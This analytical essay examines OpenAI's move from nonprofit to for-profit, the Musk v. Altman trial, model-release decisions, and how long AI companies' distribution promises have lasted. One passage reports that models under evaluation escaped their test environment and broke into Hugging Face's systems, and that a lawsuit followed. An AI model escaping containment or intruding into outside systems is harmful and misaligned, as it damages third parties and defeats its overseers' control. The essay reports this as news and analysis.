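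On September 20 Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, told Musk that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and pointed out that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an AGI dictatorship. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk replied nine minutes later that they should either do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment to stay.

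By objecting, Sutskever and Brockman risked losing Musk, who provided most of the nonprofit's cash. Sutskever had written in the same email that joining forces with him gave them their best chance of success. He also admitted that he and Brockman had let "the idea of financial return" in two or three years drive their decisions, and that they had not pushed harder about control because they thought their shares were good enough. By this account, money made them less willing to object until concern about concentrated power outweighed it.

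In a journal entry from the same month, Brockman wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon." He also asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026), he thought that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and "the economics". Refusing Musk was therefore consistent with OpenAI's stated principles and better for Brockman's finances, and he seems to have known both.

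Sharing the technology with the public hardly comes up in the September messages, which deal with shares, board seats and how much time Musk would give. It does come up in a January 2018 email from Brockman, who called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool and wrote that to keep it they should try their best to remain a nonprofit, work harder on safety and "be perceived as" a provider of public goods to researchers. "Perceived" may be loose phrasing, but in the same email he remarked, while explaining OpenAI's few conference papers, "We don't encourage paper writing." OpenAI had announced in 2015 that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and the Charter, which forecast less publishing, was still three months away.

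### What the trial added

The lawsuit also made public Brockman's longer journal entry of November 6, 2017, written after a meeting with Musk. He wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they created a company three months later, "then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers presented this as a plan to deceive him. OpenAI says that Brockman was deciding not to make a promise he might break, and that he and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms. The longer text supports OpenAI on this point. Brockman also wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

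It is harder to explain away Brockman's prediction that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit company without him. OpenAI replies that Musk and his staff knew the founders' preference, but Brockman's word "correctly" casts some doubt on that. The entry is good evidence that he was not fully candid with Musk, but weaker evidence about his candor with the public, whom he was not addressing.

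The testimony in 2026 mostly concerned money. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), Brockman said that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, about thirty times the figure in his journal, and Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked why he had not given most of it to the nonprofit. Sutskever put his own stake at about $7 billion. He also testified that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Becoming rich later does not prove that someone was seeking wealth at the start, and the salary Sutskever turned down suggests that he was not.

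Altman denied stealing a charity and argued that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). An email from the case, dated October 1, 2020 and listed by Internal Tech Emails, supports his sincerity. In it, he wrote that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars". But OpenAI had already taken Microsoft's first billion by then, and he was describing what it needed to compete with DeepMind, which is a narrower goal than benefiting humanity.

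Microsoft's motives were plainly commercial. Nadella testified that he had feared Microsoft would become "the next IBM" while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* compares the $13 billion investment with a projected return of $92 billion, about seven times as much. These motives were not improper, but they meant that OpenAI had to satisfy an investor whose aims differed from its own.

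OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, gave the most direct testimony on whether the company followed its safety rules when they were inconvenient. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that, in a recorded deposition, Murati said Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. She testified under oath, but this is one person's account of one model.

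Musk's own motives were also in question. One of OpenAI's lawyers asked the jury why he had launched xAI as a for-profit company if he believed AGI belonged in an open-source nonprofit, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The question damages Musk's credibility but doesn't show that he was wrong about OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no "smoking-gun" document had emerged after two weeks of trial. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, so it never settled the question of motive.

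### The releases under each motive

Almost all of these documents concern who would own OpenAI. The main exception is Altman's 2022 email, which deals with a decision to release a model. For the other releases, the best evidence is what the companies did. The next table shows what one would expect if a single motive had decided each case.

| Decision | If only safety had mattered | If only business had mattered | What happened |
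|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | A delay that ends when no harm appears | Paid access, with the weights kept private | OpenAI published the weights within nine months and sold no access |
| GPT-3 API, 2020 | Checks on users; weights published once others had matched the model | Paid access and exclusive deals; weights kept | Checks on users, an exclusive license for Microsoft, weights still private |
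| GPT-4's secrecy, 2023 | Methods shared with outside experts, then published when out of date | Methods hidden from competitors | Sutskever named competition first; methods still unpublished |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Release only after tests find little added danger | Release when open competitors attract customers; best model stays closed | Both |
| Meta's changes, 2024–2026 | Only dangerous models closed | Models open while advertising pays, closed once Meta sells them | Muse Spark closed, then sold; a later version published once Meta had a stronger model |
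| Restricted models, 2026 | Access widens as safeguards improve | Public sales as early as possible; valued customers first | Approved organizations first, public versions within weeks, some limits remain |

The table below applies the four tests to the safety reason in each case. Where the private record is missing, the answer is unknown.

| Decision | Given in private? | Before the money? | Followed at a cost? | Ended as the risk shrank? |
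|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | In general terms, since 2015 | Yes, by a month | Criticism, but no lost sales | Yes |
| GPT-3 API | Unknown for misuse; yes for funding | No | Partly; OpenAI refused some customers and uses | No |
| GPT-4's secrecy | Yes, as a forecast in 2016 | Yes in 2016, but competition came first by 2023 | No sign of it | No |
| gpt-oss | Unknown; Altman's 2022 plan for a similar model cited competitors | No | Slightly; the free model rivaled one OpenAI sold | Yes; OpenAI tested first, then published |
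| Meta's changes | Unknown | No | No sign of it | Partly |
| Restricted models | Unknown | No | Yes, but nobody outside knows how much | Partly |

The restriction on GPT-2 looks the most principled of these changes. OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time, and it lifted the restriction when the harms it feared did not occur. The secrecy about GPT-4 looks the most commercial, because Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said openly that competition was the main reason for it. The Decoder reported that Musk's lawsuit alleged the same thing a year later, but Sutskever's statement is better evidence.

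The restricted models of 2026 are the best recent evidence that safety can override sales. Anthropic held back its strongest model for nine weeks, although its own policy did not require it to. It is uncertain how much revenue this cost Anthropic, which was short of computing power that summer and so had less to lose by turning customers away. It also gained a great deal of publicity. Still, a company interested only in revenue could have sold the model at a high price to any business that wanted it.

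Companies in these cases have tended to quickly lift restrictions that reduced their sales and keep those that did not. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely after about two weeks, and Anthropic offered the public a model of Mythos's class after nine weeks. OpenAI has kept GPT-3's weights private for more than six years, although BLOOM matched the model's size in 2022 and OpenAI has since released the weights of a much better model. If risk alone determined how long restrictions lasted, companies would have released the older models first.

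Part of this has innocent explanations. Engineers work hardest on safeguards for products that people are waiting to buy, and releasing an old model takes work and would interest fairly few people. These explanations concern effort and demand, so they do not support safety as the reason the old weights are still private. GPT-2, the exception to the pattern, dates from before OpenAI sold access to its models.

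### Where safety and profit recommend the same act

The tests cannot show whether the most important decision, to keep the weights of the strongest models private, was principled or commercial. A lab that feared misuse would keep them private, and so would one that wanted to sell access. Either would also monitor users, ban those who tried to copy the model, and say that safety was the reason.

The two motives are hard to separate because the same ability often makes a model both dangerous and valuable. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, is worth a lot to a bank and also to a thief. As models improve, the reasons for caution and the reasons for charging money both grow. A company acting entirely on principle would therefore become more closed at about the same time as one seeking profit, so the fact that labs have become more secretive as their models have become more valuable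 is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than critics suppose.

Telling principled changes from commercial ones requires details that only one of the two motives explains. Only a commercial motive explains Microsoft's exclusive license to GPT-3. Meta's decision to publish Muse Spark Open three days after releasing a better closed model is harder to judge. The dates fit either explanation, since the extra safety training may have taken that long, or Meta may no longer have needed to protect the older model.

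OpenAI may also look worse than its competitors partly because a lawsuit by its former co-chair made its private emails and its president's journal public. Nobody has published a comparable collection of private emails about Anthropic's decision on Mythos or Google's publication rules.

### The best defense and the best case against

The best defense of OpenAI is that its first plan could not work at the scale it needed, and that it admitted this. The founders calculated in 2017 that they would need billions, but donors had given them tens of millions a year. Musk, who had promised to cover whatever others did not give, agreed that a nonprofit could not raise enough. In 2019, OpenAI told the public that it was creating a company because it needed billions of dollars. Without that money, it would probably have fallen far behind Google, leaving AI more concentrated, which the founders had set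 out to prevent. The money also paid for a free product that hundreds of millions of people now use.

Most of this is true, but it doesn't justify every change OpenAI made. The founders had wanted both to lead the field and to share what they made. Scale made it very hard to do both, and they chose to lead. A smaller OpenAI could have kept publishing, as EleutherAI did with borrowed computers, though it would have had less influence. The need for money also justifies selling access to a current model, but not an exclusive license or secrecy about a model that has been overtaken. Sutskever told the court that OpenAI's mission was "larger than the structure". He may well be right, but if the mission is compatible with any structure, nobody can use it to judge when a change has gone too far.

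The argument that the changes were commercial is that they consistently benefited OpenAI or its investors, whereas people guided by principle alone should sometimes have reached a conclusion that hurt them. When OpenAI promised to share benefits instead of technology, it kept ownership of the technology. The API brought in revenue, and secrecy about GPT-4 protected the company's lead. Once OpenAI measured distribution by the number of users, ordinary growth counted as keeping its promise. The 2025 restructuring removed the limit on investors' profits. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that Molo made a version of this argument to the jury, saying that Microsoft's money let Altman and Brockman enrich themselves while they failed to open-source their technology.

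The labs sometimes acted on principle against their commercial interests. OpenAI's founders gave up Musk's money, OpenAI published GPT-2 in full, and Anthropic delayed selling its best model. Models also became more dangerous and more valuable at the same time, which explains some of the pattern. The evidence against principled motives is much stronger in what happened after each restriction. OpenAI readily cited safety or cost when it closed something, but it has not since opened GPT-3 or described GPT-4 in detail, even though neither reason has much force now.

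On balance, OpenAI's need for money was real, and its founders believed in that need before they profited from it. Concern about misuse was also real and has become more justified as models have improved. Neither reason explains everything OpenAI kept from the public. Commercial interest best explains the exclusive license, the silence about GPT-4's methods and the old weights still held back, and OpenAI alone decided when its reasons for these restrictions no longer applied.

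## How durable public commitments have been

If a company alone decides when its reasons for a restriction no longer apply, it also decides how long its promises last. Outsiders can count on a promise only if breaking it would hurt the company, for example through lost money, staff or reputation, or a lawsuit. AI companies' commitments about distribution vary a great deal in how much breaking them would hurt the company.

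| Kind of commitment | What going back on it costs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hope | Some embarrassment | OpenAI's 2015 wish for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" |
| Forecast | Nothing; it only proves right or wrong | OpenAI's 2018 prediction that it would publish less |
| Company policy | Criticism, perhaps some staff | xAI's rule of opening each Grok model once the next is out |
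| License | Nothing for future models; current users keep their rights | The Apache 2.0 license on Mistral's first model |
| Corporate charter | A formal amendment, which a regulator may oppose | The open-source clause in OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation |
| Agreement with a regulator | A lawsuit or stricter conditions | OpenAI's restructuring agreements of October 2025 |
| Irreversible act | The company cannot go back | Publishing GPT-2's weights in 2019 |

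OpenAI's 2018 Charter was a company policy published on a web page, not a corporate charter, which a company files with a state and regulators can enforce. OpenAI could have deleted the page until the restructuring agreements required the new company to publish the Charter and adopt it as the principles for pursuing its mission.

A license commits a company only for the model it covers. Mistral cannot take back the model it released in September 2023, because the Apache license grants permanent rights. But the license did not apply to later models, and within three months Mistral was selling its next strong model only through an API.

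Publishing weights is the one commitment that no later management can reverse. Anyone can still download GPT-2, regardless of OpenAI's current views on openness. This permanence makes open weights trustworthy, but it also worries safety researchers, because OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 if it had proved dangerous.

### Why a promise needs a penalty

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why people sometimes want to face consequences if they break a promise. In his example, a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim gladly promises not to, but both know he will have no reason to keep the promise once he is free. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper could then release him safely, because the victim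 would keep quiet to avoid having his own crime revealed.

Schelling found the same logic in company law, which gives corporations the "right" to be sued. That right is useful to a firm because few people would lend it money if no court could enforce its promises.

In 2015, OpenAI's founders avoided binding themselves by qualifying their promises with phrases such as "as possible" and "when applicable", so donors and recruits had to take them on trust. The promises were easy to make at the time because OpenAI had no product to give away.

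Keeping a promise of openness costs more as models become more valuable. In a hypothetical example, a company would earn $1 million in the first year by closing its best model, and that gain would grow fivefold each year. Breaking its promise would cost it $10 million a year in goodwill and staff. The company does better to stay open for the first two years, but in the third year closing would earn $25 million, and the promise fails even if everyone at the company is as honest as before. In this example, the promise lasts only if the penalty for breaking it grows along with the gain from closing.

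Douglass North and Barry Weingast, in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), showed how a government might acquire such a penalty. Seventeenth-century English kings forced subjects to lend them money and often repaid it late. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation, the king could no longer dismiss judges at will, and people with an interest in repayment had a veto. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest on its long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade. The government could borrow more because it had become harder for it to break its promises to lenders. Some later historians doubt that the new institutions mattered so much. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that British borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after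 1688.

If North and Weingast are right, a promise becomes credible when the people it protects can stop it from being broken. OpenAI's investors had that power. Microsoft held approval rights over major transactions, and the 2024 investors' terms would convert their money into debt if OpenAI did not restructure. The public, whom broad distribution was supposed to serve, had no vote, contract or money to withdraw. Microsoft's exclusive license to GPT-3 lasted more than five years and ended only when the two companies renegotiated it.

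OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to act for the public, used its strongest power in November 2023 when it fired Altman, saying it had lost confidence in his candor. After pressure from employees and Microsoft, he was back within five days. Two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Murray and Andhov, two law professors, conclude in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026) that commercial interests prevailed over the mechanism built to keep OpenAI accountable. The dispute was about Altman's honesty, not distribution, so it is only indirect evidence about distribution promises. But it showed that a legal power offers little protection if the staff and the largest investor can undo its use within a week. England's Parliament could make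 a more credible threat to remove a king because its side had already removed two in forty years.

### Why the court never ruled on OpenAI's promise

Musk's lawsuit was the most serious attempt to enforce OpenAI's founding mission in court. He made two main claims. The first was breach of charitable trust, which means using money given for a charitable purpose for something else. Musk, who had donated $38 million, argued that Altman and Brockman had turned the charity into a business. The second was unjust enrichment, the claim that they had made themselves rich at the charity's expense.

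According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), a win for Musk could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit company.

OpenAI's lawyers answered that OpenAI had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever. One of them, Sarah Eddy, told the jury that Musk's donations had no conditions attached, so he had no charitable trust to enforce. If she was right, even a donor who gave tens of millions of dollars could not hold OpenAI to its founding statements, and someone who had only read the launch post would have an even weaker case.

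On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The deadline was three years, and they concluded that he had known enough about the events he complained of more than three years before he sued. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed both claims as untimely. She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. She saw so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

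Because the claims were filed too late, nobody had to decide whether OpenAI had made a binding promise or broken it. As Murray and Andhov write, a verdict on a time limit "is a statement about timing, not purpose".

The finding is easy to understand, since Musk had publicly called the GPT-3 license "the opposite of open" in September 2020, more than three years before he sued. But it exposes a difficulty with any promise that erodes slowly. A plaintiff who sues over the first small step has little harm to show. If someone had sued in 2019, for example, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit still controlled the company and that investors' profits were capped. But waiting until the harm is obvious may mean missing the deadline. Time limits on lawsuits exist for good reasons, since memories fade and a company's investors need legal certainty, but they make it easier to abandon a promise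 in announced stages than all at once.

Musk's lawyers said they would appeal. Judge Gonzalez Rogers suggested that they would struggle, because the jury had decided a question of fact and appeal courts seldom overturn such findings. Murray and Andhov expect an appeal court to consider at most a narrow legal question, perhaps that of when a reasonable person should have understood that OpenAI had changed. An appeal might therefore succeed without a ruling on the promise.

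Musk's antitrust claims, that OpenAI and Microsoft created a monopoly and discouraged investors from funding rivals, remained open after the verdict. The judge had split them from the rest of the lawsuit and told the lawyers that it was not clear to her that they were good claims, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk loses case against Sam Altman over OpenAI's overhaul*. Because they concern competition, a ruling on them would not settle what OpenAI owed the public either.

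Musk was a rare plaintiff because he was a large donor who could afford a three-week trial. He also owned a competitor, which let OpenAI portray the case as sabotage. Murray and Andhov conclude that private individuals cannot be relied on to enforce a nonprofit's obligations, which leaves enforcement to the state.

### What the attorneys general secured

Unlike Musk, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object before OpenAI restructured, and they had leverage because the company needed to finish the deal. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta said that a year and a half of investigation and negotiation had won concessions to ensure that "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose", that safety would come first and that OpenAI would stay in California.

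The restructuring agreements contain 20 concessions. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the most important is that directors of the new company must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security. The campaign still thought the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it a substantial improvement on the original plan.

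The concessions mostly determine who makes decisions at OpenAI. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors, must approve major changes in writing, and has a safety committee that can halt a model's release. Not For Private Gain lists no concession that requires OpenAI to publish research or weights, offer a free product, or give the public a particular share of its profits. The concessions address distribution only through the mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and through the 2018 Charter. The attorneys general could not easily have enforced anything more generous, because by 2025 OpenAI had few specific distribution promises left.

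In September 2026 Not For Private Gain went through the concessions one by one. It rated them as follows:

| Rating | Concessions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The nonprofit keeps its power over the company's directors; the Charter is still online |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorneys general; nonprofit approval of major changes |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
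| Uncertain | 1 | Independent board committees and conflict-of-interest rules |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; giving the nonprofit enough staff; an independent majority on the company's board |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board; an annual public report |

Thirteen of the 20 commitments look satisfactory, but eight of those are only presumed to be, often because nothing about them is public. An agreement with a regulator may be enforceable even if the people it protects can't see it.

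The best evidence that the agreements matter came from Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee. He testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. A delay is the kind of penalty Schelling's argument requires, because a delayed model earns nothing. But nobody has disclosed which models were delayed or for how long, so the delays may have cost OpenAI very little.

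A more severe test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. By June 27, OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious behavior by its agents to the evaluation but saw no need to stop it. It is unclear whether anyone told the safety committee. Not For Private Gain found no sign that this committee of part-time directors had its own staff, although the agreements require the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs.

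### What has happened since the September review

OpenAI had a year to appoint a nonprofit-only director besides Kolter. At the time of Not For Private Gain's review, OpenAI had not named one. Two directors who had joined in July sat on both boards. On September 9 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and had since advised the US government's AI testing center. He also joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

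The appointment met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard on the first year of the California agreement, calls it the bare minimum, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still also sit on the company's board. That is a fair criticism of the nonprofit's independence, since the directors overseeing the company are mostly overseeing themselves. But OpenAI did keep this commitment, which specified a number and a date. Whether it has kept its commitment to put the mission first on safety is still in dispute.

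OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was due by about the end of October 2026, and it is unclear whether the company published it on time. The report may reveal little, because the board of a public benefit corporation decides how to weigh the public's interests and what to report about them (Ebrahim, 2026). Not For Private Gain had proposed eight topics for the report, including how OpenAI would carry out its pledge to help a careful rival and whether the nonprofit would keep its powers after a stock market listing. None of these topics covers who gets to use OpenAI's technology.

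A coalition including the Economic Security Project, an American advocacy group, has asked California to do more. It wanted Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and to examine whether the Foundation's structure protected it from conflicts of interest. The *OpenAI Report Card* gives an example of such a conflict. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another board member held shares.

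On November 16, California sued OpenAI, including the Foundation, over the Hugging Face attack. The state attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public with assurances that it tested its models under strict control. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order changes in the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

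If California wins its deception claim, a company's public statements about its safety practices will carry legal weight even without a signed agreement. Statements about distribution would gain less weight because, while someone can check whether a company monitored its tests, hardly anyone could prove that OpenAI had failed to distribute AI as broadly "as possible".

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google belongs to an ordinary corporation, OpenAI is a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a trust. Lévesque concludes that all three favor money over mission when the two conflict. Kolter's testimony and Anthropic's nine-week delay in selling a Mythos-class model are evidence against so broad a conclusion. But both involved delays, and none of the structures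 has yet made a company permanently give up a major source of income.

### Promising less when promises are enforceable

A state can also make companies follow their own policies. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, exposes a company to penalties if it breaks its published safety framework. Previously, a company could abandon such a policy and face only some criticism.

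OpenAI responded partly by writing a second, weaker policy. Its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets out when a model is safe to release. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain compared the two:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
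| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Largely not covered |
| A model that reaches the most dangerous level | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |

The stronger document remains in force as company policy, but the legal penalties apply to the weaker one. The law has not necessarily failed, since a modest commitment that a state can enforce may protect people better than an ambitious one that the company can drop. But penalties also give a company a reason to promise only what it is sure to do.

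The weaker policy has already caused disputes. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on the danger of losing control of a model, and so might have broken the California law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

OpenAI has only partly kept the commitments in its Preparedness Framework. It had promised to review the framework at least once a year and to update it before any model reached the "Critical" level of danger. By September 2026 the document was 17 months old, and OpenAI had rated its upcoming model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity without first publishing the update. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and evaluation, and announced in August that it would adopt new safeguards and revise the framework. It partly followed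 the policy's purpose but missed the schedule, which was the easiest part for outsiders to check.

### What systematic audits have measured

These cases come mostly from critics and litigants, who look for failures, but researchers have also scored companies systematically. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies accepted eight voluntary commitments drawn up by the White House, on matters such as safety testing, labeling AI-generated content and protecting unreleased weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores each company's public disclosures using a detailed guide based on those commitments.

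The 16 companies scored 52 percent on average, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still protect its weights well, because the researchers scored companies on public evidence. They concluded that companies should have to disclose how they keep their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

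The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they built a model, what it can do and how people use it. The 2025 edition examined 13 companies, which scored an average of 40 points, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had also changed the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which may explain part of the fall.

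A lab can publish a model's weights without being fully open. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all published weights, yet each scored between 26 and 32 on the index, below OpenAI's 35. Anyone could download their models, but the companies disclosed little about the training data or computing used to build them.

Neither audit can show whether companies have kept their promises of distribution. The White House commitments did not include sharing models, profits or decisions, and the one on model weights was to keep them secure. A company can therefore get the top score for meeting those commitments after abandoning much of what it once said about openness. The transparency index records how much a company discloses but not what it promised to disclose, so a company that broke its promise can get the same score as one that never made any. An audit of distribution would have to start with the promises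 and record when the company departed from each one.

### How long promises of distribution lasted

The table covers the main distribution commitments of the companies discussed so far. Years run from the promise to the first clear departure from it, or to December 2026 if there has been none.

| Commitment | Form | Made | First departure | Years kept | Cost of departing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
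| OpenAI: AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" | Hope | December 2015 | GPT-2 withheld, February 2019 | 3.2 | Criticism; later a lawsuit, which failed |
| OpenAI: "seek to open source technology" | Corporate charter | December 2015 | None that anyone could prove, given "when applicable" | Unmeasurable | Untested |
| OpenAI: benefits spread "as widely and evenly" as possible | Wording in tax returns | Tax year 2016 | Wording dropped, November 2025 | 8 returns | Little |
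| OpenAI: no secrecy "for private benefit" | Policy | About 2017 | Exclusive GPT-3 license, September 2020 | About 3 | Criticism |
| OpenAI: help a careful rival close to AGI | Policy, later covered by the restructuring agreements | April 2018 | None; no occasion so far | 8.6 | Possible action by regulators |
| OpenAI: cap on investors' profits | Investment contracts | March 2019 | Cap removed, October 2025 | 6.6 | A 26 percent stake for the nonprofit and 20 concessions |
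| OpenAI: GPT-2's weights | Irreversible act | November 2019 | None possible | 7.1 | Does not apply |
| Stability AI: free commercial use | Policy, through its license | August 2022 | Limits on new models, late 2023 | 1.3 | Lost goodwill |
| Mistral: an open approach to AI | Policy | September 2023 | API-only model, December 2023 | 0.2 | Some criticism |
| Meta: "open source" general intelligence "responsibly" | Stated aim | January 2024 | Muse Spark closed, April 2026 | 2.2 | Criticism |
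| DeepSeek: not to go closed | Founder's statement | 2024 | None known | About 2 | Untested |
| xAI: open each Grok once the next is out | Policy | February 2025 | Grok 3 still closed, July 2025 | 0.4 | None visible |
| OpenAI: mission and nonprofit control | Agreement with regulators | October 2025 | None established | 1.1 | Possible lawsuit |

Five companies clearly departed from six statements and policies where the only penalty for doing so was criticism: OpenAI's launch statement and its pledge about secrecy, and the promises of Stability AI, Mistral, Meta and xAI. None lasted much longer than three years, and half lasted less than a year and a half. OpenAI's profit cap, which it could remove only with investors' consent and after regulators had examined the plan, lasted more than six years. Removing it also cost OpenAI far more than any of the other departures cost the company involved.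 The regulators' involvement delayed the change by most of a year and altered its terms, but did not prevent it.

Some promises have lasted even though the labs faced no penalty for breaking them. DeepSeek's founder could change his mind about releasing models openly at any time, but the company has had less need than Mistral or Stability AI to sell access to its models. OpenAI's phrase about spreading benefits stayed in its tax returns for years because repeating it required nothing of OpenAI. Promises may therefore last because they are easy to keep or too vague to break.

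Companies have kept promises about a particular model more reliably than promises about all their future models. OpenAI released both the full GPT-2 and gpt-oss within a few months of saying it would, and Meta kept its promise about Muse Spark 1.2 in nine weeks. These promises were easier to keep because the company already knew what the model could do and roughly what giving it away would cost. xAI is a partial exception because it delivered Grok 2 but did so months later than Musk had suggested.

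Thirteen commitments are too few for firm conclusions, especially since eight come from OpenAI. The dates also depend on judgment. OpenAI's launch statement lasted 2.3 years if the 2018 Charter counts as the first departure from it, or 4.5 years if the GPT-3 API does. Promises made since 2024 have had little time to be broken. Famous broken promises are also easier to find than modest ones that companies kept.

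Even a larger sample would not show whether legal force makes promises last, because companies choose which promises to make binding. They may do so only where they already intend to keep the promise or where investors insist on it. The profit cap may have lasted longer because it was hard to remove, or because OpenAI had no strong reason to remove it until investors demanded ordinary shares in 2024. These explanations are hard to separate with only one cap to examine.
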